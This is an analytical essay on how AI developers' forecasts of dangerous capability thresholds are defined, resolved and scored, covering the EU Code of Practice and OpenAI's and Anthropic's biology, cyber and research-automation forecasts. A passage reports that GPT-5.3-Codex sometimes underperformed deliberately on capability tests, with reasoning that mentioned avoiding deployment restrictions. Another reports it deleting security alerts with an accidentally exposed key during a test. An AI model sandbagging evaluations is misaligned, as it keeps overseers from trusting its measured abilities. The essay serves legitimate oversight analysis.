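Even when outsiders take part, the developer decides where the model stands, taking their evaluation results into account. The chapter does not require outsiders to re-run the developer's own tests, so their results may differ because they used another test, with no way to tell whether the developer made a mistake. They keep control over publishing their findings. After release, the company must give further outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These later evaluators could show that a "no" was wrong, though perhaps long after the company had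 acted on it.

The company's Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These would help the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, to notice a badly run test, such as one in which the model scored lower because it refused to answer some questions. If the model refused half of them, five random samples would include at least one refusal 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If it refused a tenth, the chance would be only 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), although losing a tenth of the marks would be more than enough to turn a pass into the 57% score in the invented case. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 50 would raise that chance above 99%. But however many it received, the samples wouldn't show that the company had decided against an extra month of elicitation.

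The AI Office gets the company's unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. It also gets the full Model Report, except anything that national security law forbids the company to share, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets much less, because a company has to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. A forecast of when its next big advance will arrive could easily count as sensitive commercial information.

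### Nobody has to score the estimates

The chapter's rules on safety margins come closest to using a forecasting record. When a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for the limitations of its assessments, and one of the examples given is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that had repeatedly underestimated its models should therefore be more cautious about the next one. But the chapter gives no method for measuring that accuracy. It is also unclear whether a timeline estimate counts as a similar assessment, since the phrase appears in a passage about judging a particular model's risk. A company could comply by reviewing its past test results without looking at its past forecasts.

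The yearly review of the framework does not fill this gap. The company has to check whether its processes suit its models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has kept to them, but not whether last year's estimates came true. It must keep the estimates up to date and record in a changelog how and why it changed the framework. However, the signatories and the AI Office agree to treat information about future developments as "subject to change". This is fair to a company whose plans change, but it also lets a company replace a forecast shortly before the event and leave its earlier error in an old version of a confidential document.

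The lack of a score removes one reason to suppress a crossing into the next risk tier, as Chan's flat fee does, but the Code has no equivalent of the audit that Chan relied on.

The AI Office could still score the forecasts itself. It receives each version of the framework, and later the Model Reports with the company's test results, so it could compare the two if the estimates were precise enough. An estimate of "nine to eighteen months" is not precise enough unless the company also says how likely it thinks the crossing into the next tier is to fall within that range. A crossing after two years would be unremarkable if the company had given the range a 50% chance of being right, but a serious miss if it had given 95%.

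### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the Code, and also serves as its safety framework under California law. It contains three tiers each for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. Tier 2 for weapons closely follows OpenAI's "High" biology threshold. Tier 3 covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological one from start to finish without human help.

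OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable, but a tester would still have to decide what counts as "substantial" help to a small organisation, or as a "reasonably hardened" target. To make the tiers more concrete, OpenAI sets performance levels on proxy tests in advance, and a model that reaches one of these levels may have reached the tier. Setting the levels beforehand would stop a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the score. But OpenAI leaves the levels out of the public document, so most readers cannot check that they stayed the same.

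Reaching the level does not decide the outcome on its own either, because OpenAI also considers expert opinion, attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour, and sometimes third-party tests. It makes the final decision by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". There is a good argument for this, since proxy tests are imperfect and a mechanical rule could force a company to accept a result it knows is flawed. But it means that OpenAI, when forecasting, would be predicting its own judgment as well as its model's ability.

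The framework also confirms that OpenAI uses precautionary classification, which makes it hard to know which tier it should forecast next. The "Critical" level that OpenAI could not rule out for Astra covers much the same abilities as Tier 3 for cyberattack. If the Astra decision means the model has reached Tier 3, the Code requires OpenAI to define a fourth tier and forecast when its models will reach it. If the decision means only that the model might have reached Tier 3, the forecast for Tier 3 is still unresolved.

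OpenAI has no real tiers for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. That may well be right, but the Code requires tiers for four risks, including manipulation, and allows other criteria only for risks outside those four. Since a company must make a forecast only for risks with tiers, leaving out the tiers also removes the duty to forecast. In its public summary, OpenAI also says it "may" consult outside evaluators, whereas the Code requires them unless an exception applies. The version that OpenAI gives the AI Office could be stricter on both points.

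OpenAI's public framework contains no timeline estimates for any risk. OpenAI may still have made them, because the Code allows companies to leave them out of the summary. But other governments and companies cannot learn from it when OpenAI expects to reach its next risk tier, and nobody outside the company and the AI Office can later check whether its forecast was right.

Vague commitments were common before OpenAI published this document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that many of the low scores did not reflect technical limits.

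They found independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Outside vetting matters more when nobody inside a company has the job of challenging its safety decisions, but they concluded that the frameworks were too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, or would take it "as appropriate". Some had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and where there was no changelog, outsiders could not easily distinguish this from a sensible revision. The Code directly improves on this by requiring a changelog.

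The scores are partly subjective, and they measure what companies wrote, so a firm with good unwritten habits would do badly. The researchers, all from SaferAI, also took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, worked on the assessment. Someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for a young technology would give less weight to the low totals. The finding about vague language depends less on the comparison with aviation and matters more for forecasts, since vague commitments and thresholds are hard to check afterwards.

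### What a usable estimate would look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies writing a framework under the Code. Its entry for cyberattack has blanks for the probability that the developer will exceed its highest tier so far within a given number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until that happens. It also has spaces for the justification, assumptions and uncertainties.

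A developer might fill in a 20% chance within 12 months, with percentiles of 6, 24 and 60 months. This is far more useful than "nine to eighteen months". A year later, the forecast would have a Brier score of 0.04 if no crossing had happened and 0.64 if one had. The percentiles could also be checked over many forecasts, since about one crossing in ten should come before the 10th percentile and half before the 50th. But collecting enough forecasts would take a long time. A company with tiers for four risks makes only four forecasts at once, and a single strong model could settle several of them together. Ten companies would produce forty forecasts, but each company would have its own tiers.

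The template also gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches METR's first cyber tier if, with thorough elicitation, it solves half of the attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second tier applies the same rule to 40-hour challenges. An outsider with access to the model and a suitable set of challenges could test this without asking the developer how it interprets "substantial". METR is less precise about biology, where it presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on proxy tests as certain models that their developers had already given a precautionary classification. The biology tier therefore depends on decisions that developers made under uncertainty.

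Even a tier defined by a number can be changed. In the August 2025 version of METR's template, a model reached the tier for automated AI research if it succeeded half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours. The November version raised the figure to 40 hours. If the length of project that models can handle doubles every six months, this fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings and would delay the crossing by roughly 14 months. METR offers its tiers only as examples and tells developers they may choose others, so its revision misled nobody. But if a company made the same change after forecasting a crossing within a year, its forecast could come true under one definition and fail under the other.

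The template's timeline entry has no space to name who will resolve the forecast, and no rule for what happens to the forecast when the tier changes. It also omits the test that will settle the question, the pass mark, the minimum elicitation effort and the treatment of precautionary classifications. The Code sets a minimum, so a company could add all of these, usually in no more than a few sentences.

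### Enforcement in late 2026

The Code is voluntary. A developer that does not sign it can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, and then has no explicit duty to forecast. The European Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though signing does not prove it. The Commission says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that choose another route.

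The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying law took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

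The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. According to the Future of Life Institute page, they also wanted a separate foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow frontier AI developments and work out what they meant for its decisions.

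Such a unit could quickly compare a company's old estimates with its later Model Reports, since the AI Office already receives both. Checking whether the company was right to report that a model had not reached the next risk tier would be much harder. The unit would need access to the model, a suitable test and people who know how to elicit the model's best performance.

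## OpenAI's forecasts on biology, cyberattack and automated research

OpenAI leaves timeline estimates out of its public European framework, but it has announced forecasts elsewhere. In 2025 it warned that coming models would reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in biology, and later in cyberattack. It also set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI has since declared that goal met and treated models as "High" in both biology and cyberattack, relying on its own definitions and mostly on its own tests.

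### The biology warning

OpenAI published its biology forecast on 18 June 2025 in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company expected that "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology", the level at which they could help novices create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI judged that its models at the time, including the reasoning model o3, were still below this level.

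The forecast didn't specify a date, probability or model, so it can't be proven wrong while OpenAI keeps releasing models. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was slightly more specific in an interview quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). He expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach the level.

A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and activated the safeguards for that level, but admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave the same explanation publicly. The safeguards included training the model to refuse suspicious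 requests and flagging others for expert review.

The test results had apparently changed little. *ChatGPT Agent*, from ailabwatch, a newsletter that follows companies' safety claims, found that the new model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, also ran outside biology evaluations, but OpenAI made the decision. OpenAI may have thought that the agent's tools made it more dangerous than the scores suggested, or it may have become less willing to accept uncertainty. Either would be a good reason to add safeguards, but only the first would be evidence that the forecast was right.

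The forecast may also have made a "yes" more likely by leading OpenAI to prepare for one. By June, OpenAI had put early versions of its biology safeguards on o3 and other models, and a committee of its board had reviewed the plan. A company that has already built most of its safeguards has less reason to dispute a borderline result. This kind of preparation benefits the public, but it also means a forecast can come true without any change in what the models can do.

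OpenAI has continued to treat later models as "High" in biology, starting with the main reasoning model in GPT-5. The evidence in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published in February 2026, was still mixed. On a test of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every model compared scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. But on a set of virology questions from SecureBio, every model beat the median expert's 22.1%. Both are written tests. In June 2025, OpenAI had said it was investing in laboratory studies in which novices work on harmless substitute tasks. Such studies would come much closer to testing the ability that its threshold describes.

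OpenAI also said that it counts refusals as correct answers when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that safety training can't hide an ability. This makes a "yes" more likely. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. A model that did this and got half of the remaining questions right would ordinarily score 35%, but would score 65% under OpenAI's rule. Only the second score would meet the 60% pass mark in the earlier invented case.

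### Why a developer might say yes without proof

OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent was precautionary, and the company had not shown that the model was past the threshold. In June, the company argued that nobody should wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards need to be. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

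The case for this is strong when a mistake in one direction does far more harm than a mistake in the other. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them would do 50 units of harm. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. A developer that followed this rule would often be right to apply safeguards to models that are probably below the threshold.

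But an outsider who hears "we are treating this model as High" then learns only that the developer puts the chance that the model has reached that level above 2%. If the announcement also settles a forecast that models would reach "High", the forecaster gets full credit for something that may well not have happened. A cautious developer that predicts its models will reach "High" therefore looks like a good forecaster, and the more cautious it is, the earlier its predictions appear to come true.

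Some precautionary classifications are stronger evidence than this. If a model is the first to pass a series of demanding tests, there is reason to think it more dangerous than its predecessors. OpenAI's classification in cyberattack had more of this kind of support than its classification in biology.

### The cyberattack warning

In the November 2025 system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI judged the model to be below "High" in cybersecurity but expected "models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". OpenAI repeated this sentence in the card for its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which it also placed below the threshold.

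OpenAI published a longer warning between the two, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, on 10 December. It reported that scores on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. OpenAI expected this trend to continue, and was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels". Preparing this way would make sense even if OpenAI thought any particular model had only a 10% chance of reaching "High", so it would be wrong to score the statement as a confident forecast.

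The December warning also described the threshold loosely, as the ability to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. In the February system card, OpenAI cited a definition centred on automation, which requires a model to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A model that helps a skilled intruder work faster might meet the December description but not the February one.

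On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The company had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that they all required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack, and consistency, which lets an attacker work at scale or avoid detection. It used one benchmark with a pass mark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own tests on a nearly final version.

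| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | OpenAI | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench: attacks on real web applications | OpenAI | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range: 15 attacks on simulated networks | OpenAI | 53% | 80% |
| Network attack simulation | Irregular | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Irregular | 75% | 72% |
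| Evading defences | Irregular | 52% | 53% |

Both OpenAI and Irregular found a clear improvement in attacks on simulated networks, but little or none elsewhere. The older general-purpose model GPT-5.2-thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories. However, Irregular tested the two models with different agent software, which makes the comparison less reliable. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge on another Irregular benchmark, which tests multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

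OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below "High" because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, on which the two models scored 87% and 90%. It ran 34 challenges three times each, so the models differed by about three attempts out of 102, and repeating the test could easily have reversed their order. If OpenAI judged consistency mainly by this benchmark, a forecast about the "High" threshold depended on a difference that could be due to chance. The text of the system card does not give the pass marks, so readers can't tell how close either model came to them.

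OpenAI also had to make many choices for Cyber Range. It added four scenarios for this release, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of them while GPT-5.2-Codex solved none. On the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight, a smaller gap as a share of scenarios. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). That is a reasonable standard for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but a generous one where a failed attempt raises the alarm.

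At least one of OpenAI's scoring choices made a "yes" less likely. In a scenario about evading security software, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts, then found a key in a log that OpenAI had accidentally exposed. It used the key to delete the alerts and complete the task. OpenAI fixed the mistake and recorded a failure when the model could no longer succeed. Another evaluator might have counted the original success, since real attackers also exploit administrators' mistakes. The model would then have scored 87%.

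OpenAI acknowledged that its three benchmarks have limits. The capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders ready to interrupt an attack. OpenAI therefore considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for "High", so these benchmarks alone could not have shown that its forecast was correct, however well the model did.

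Low scores are not entirely reliable evidence either, because even occasional deliberate underperformance makes it harder to rule out an ability. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions about its abilities, in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour overall.

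Shorter accounts of the decision sometimes left out OpenAI's doubts. In a post reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone tracking forecasts from that post would have marked the November prediction as correct. The system card does not support that, because it says OpenAI could not be certain the model had the abilities in question.

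The next decision concerned "Critical", the level above "High". A model reaches it by developing working exploits of all severity levels for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 22 September it had released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as "our first model to reach the Critical level" in cybersecurity.

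"Reach" is much firmer than "cannot rule out". If it describes a demonstrated ability, Astra has also passed "High", and the November 2025 forecast came true within about ten months. That would also suggest that OpenAI now has to add a fourth cyber tier to its European framework. However, OpenAI's 2025 warnings were about "High", so the "Critical" decision does not confirm any forecast in them about "Critical".

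### Scoring a forecast with three possible answers

A yes-or-no question forces a precautionary classification into one of two answers that do not fit. A resolver could instead choose between "shown", when the evidence establishes a crossing, "ruled out", when the evidence excludes one, and "undetermined". OpenAI's decisions would then look like this, if one accepts its reading of the evidence:

| Model | Threshold | OpenAI's decision | Three-way resolution |
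|---|---|---|---|
| o3, June 2025 | "High" in biology | Below the threshold | Ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" in biology | Treated as "High" without definitive evidence | Undetermined |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | "High" in cybersecurity | Below the threshold | Ruled out |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "High" in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Undetermined |
| Astra, August 2026 | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Undetermined |
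| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Reached the threshold | Shown |

To extend the Brier score to three answers, the resolver adds the squared gaps between the forecast and the result for each answer, then halves the total to keep it on the same scale as the two-answer score. OpenAI gave no probabilities, so its forecasts cannot be scored, but two invented forecasters can illustrate the effect of the extra answer. Both give a 10% chance that the tests will rule out a crossing. The confident one expects the tests to prove a crossing, while the doubtful one expects an unclear result.

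| Forecast | Yes-or-no score, counting "undetermined" as "yes" | Three-way score if "undetermined" | Three-way score if "shown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: 80% shown, 10% undetermined, 10% ruled out | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Doubtful: 20% shown, 70% undetermined, 10% ruled out | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Under the yes-or-no rule, the two get the same excellent score for ChatGPT agent, although they disagreed about nearly everything. The three-way rule gives them different scores. OpenAI's June 2025 statement that models "will reach" the threshold reads more like the confident forecast, and on that reading it did badly when ChatGPT agent came out. Read the same way, OpenAI's cyber forecast scores 0.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which improves to 0.03 if the later verdict on Astra counts as proof that a model had passed "High".

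Nothing about this would require weaker safeguards. OpenAI could have protected ChatGPT agent exactly as it did and recorded the forecast as undetermined.

The third answer has its own weakness, because a developer can produce it at will. A company that forecasts an unclear result can make sure of one by running few tests, and a company whose model has plainly crossed the threshold can say that more study is needed. Leaving undetermined cases out of the score would be worse, because a developer could then remove embarrassing forecasts from the record by calling them undetermined. It would help if the developer stated in its forecast what evidence would count as "shown" and as "ruled out", and if someone outside the company decided whether that evidence was there.

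### The research intern

On 28 October 2025, Altman held a livestream about OpenAI's plans. The company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). OpenAI calls the intern-level assistant a goal, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, based on an Engadget report, describes Altman as "predicting" it.

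The difference matters for OpenAI's record, because a forecast is what someone believes will happen and a goal is what they will try to bring about. A company can sensibly announce a goal with a 30% chance of success if trying is worthwhile, so missing it would not show that anyone had misjudged the odds. Meeting it would not show foresight either, because OpenAI controls the budget, staff and computing power that go into its research agents and can use all of them to reach the goal. Doing so is ordinary business, unlike adjusting the definition afterwards to get a "yes", but an outsider who sees only the announcement cannot easily tell which of these happened.

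In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. The post defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It cited no earlier definition and set no minimum success rate. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

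Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily its staff used the agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek notes that the second figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a task adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours and succeeds.

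The more direct evidence came from an AI classifier that judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The text of the announcement gives no success rate for tasks lasting a few days, the length mentioned in the definition.

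OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly completed 40 of 100 tasks and clearly failed 40, with 20 uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the real one could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

OpenAI gave more detailed figures on 18 November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

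OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not isolate a change in ability. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them only those tasks, success rates will rise even if the agents stay the same. But if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work within each time range, the figures will understate the improvement.

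With these numbers, the verdict on the intern depends heavily on the definition:

| Possible definition of a research intern | Met? |
|---|---|
| Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a few days | Yes, by OpenAI's measurements |
| Completes 40% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | Yes in October, at 46% |
| Completes half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | No in October, at 46% |
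| Completes half of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | No in October, at 35% |

OpenAI's definition is reasonable, since human interns also need direction and often fail. But the other definitions would have been reasonable too, and a reader in October 2025 could not have known which one would apply. OpenAI can still avoid this ambiguity with its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could publish the kinds of task, the required success rate and the amount of human help allowed well before it knows the result.

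### The same ability under a safety threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI used two internal tests to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. In one, the model had to reproduce changes that staff had made to a large body of company code. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on the code changes and slightly worse on the diagnoses.

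Seven months later, OpenAI announced that it had an automated intern. This is not a contradiction, because an intern can do much less than a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI had newer models by September. The October figures also suggest that a single agent was still some way from matching a mid-career engineer. The agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which a capable engineer would presumably finish unaided.

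Yet the threshold depends on how much the agents help OpenAI's researchers as a group, and each researcher can run several agents at once. Together, agents that often fail could still be worth as much as one good engineer. The September announcement included figures for the whole research organisation but did not explain how the intern related to the threshold. The two verdicts also had different consequences for OpenAI, since a company gains publicity when it declares a research goal met and takes on new obligations when it declares a safety threshold crossed.

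Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of this acceleration at about the same time as the company publicized it. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish the warning if it only wanted to advertise its agents.

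Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that similar tools had not significantly sped up its own AI progress, whereas OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". The two companies may have been measuring different things. Most of OpenAI's figures measure activity, such as tasks completed and experiments run, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them. If agents did a fifth of a project's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1.25 times as fast, and a shortage of computing power could reduce the gain further. Both companies could therefore be right about their own progress, or one could have better agents than the other.

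Neither company's finding settles which explanation is right, because each company studied its own staff with its own measures. At METR, an outside group that tests publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. If that continues, developers will have more reason to say they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and more of their forecasts will come true without anyone showing that a model has crossed one.

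## Anthropic's forecasts and its changing capability thresholds

Anthropic made a biology forecast in February 2025, four months before OpenAI's warning. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) reported "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". An ASL, or AI Safety Level, is a set of protections against misuse and theft, and Anthropic's models then ran under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

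In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, with new filters to block dangerous answers about biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. The forecast seemed to have come true within three months, although Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had "not determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might go back to ASL-2 after further study.

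Whether the forecast was right depends on which event it described:

- Anthropic applies ASL-3 to its next model. This happened for Opus 4 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time under ASL-2.
- The next model needs ASL-3. Anthropic had not established this for Opus 4.
- The next model may need ASL-3. This is closest to the wording, and it came true as soon as Anthropic could not rule the need out.

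Anthropic also strongly influenced the outcome. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next frontier model stronger protections even if it had not found them necessary, so that it would be ready early and could start improving them. This was sensible preparation, but anyone who knew of the decision could have predicted the ASL-3 release without knowing anything about the model.

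The meaning of "ASL-3 safeguards" also changed between the forecast and the release of Opus 4. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker was more likely to get help with a weapon by tricking the model than by stealing it. The change made the forecast safeguards slightly easier to provide, though it does not affect whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

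### What the biology tests established

The most direct test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reported as an "uplift" of 2.53 times. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

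Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was therefore below the limit of 2.8, and everyone who used the model still made critical errors. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have given an uplift of 2.86, which is above the limit.

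The marking scheme mattered even more. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May, Deloitte had updated its scheme, and the same model's figure was 1.53. Had the old scheme raised Opus 4's figure in the same proportion, its uplift would have been about 3.5, well over the limit. The change may not have affected both models equally, but it could have determined whether a forecast that the next model would exceed 2.8 came true.

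No model could have reached the upper mark of 5, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative mark of 0.8, which a model could reach. This was presumably the average score of 80% that Anthropic had set in advance for the February trial.

Another test asked the model to work through the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3, and one above 80% would count as evidence that the model had reached it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% in February, which was inconclusive. In May, Anthropic used two versions of the test. Opus 4 scored 83% on one, taking the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other. The first score was therefore evidence that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, the second was inconclusive, and the result of the trial with people was just inside the limit for ruling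 ASL-3 out.

Specialists who questioned Opus 4 at length found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but that it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was not certain the model posed a severe risk. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked exactly how Anthropic had got from its tests to its decision to add safeguards. The results support that decision, but they don't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

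Anthropic worded the threshold differently in two documents that month. In the system card, it asked whether a model could help people obtain "and deploy" a weapon, while in the ASL-3 report it wrote "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helped with production but not deployment would meet only the second definition.

Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but in February 2026 it called the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

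### Replacing an entry-level researcher

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. For a while, Anthropic could use automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, because a model that couldn't do short research tasks couldn't do the whole job.

By November 2025 this argument no longer held. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model had passed the marks on most of these tests. It sped up a piece of low-level code by a factor of 252, against a mark of 100, and the training of a small language model by a factor of 16.5, against a mark of 4. On a set of tasks based on the company's own research, it scored 0.604 against a mark of 0.6. It still fell short on the hardest part of a task to build a compiler, a program that translates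 a programming language into instructions a computer can run.

None of this showed that Opus 4.5 could replace a researcher. Anthropic had designed the tests so that a low score would rule this out, while a high score would only prompt a closer look. The tests didn't cover managing weeks of unclear work or cooperating with colleagues, which a junior researcher also has to do. Once models passed the tests, Anthropic needed other evidence, so it turned to its own staff.

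| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 18 | 16 |
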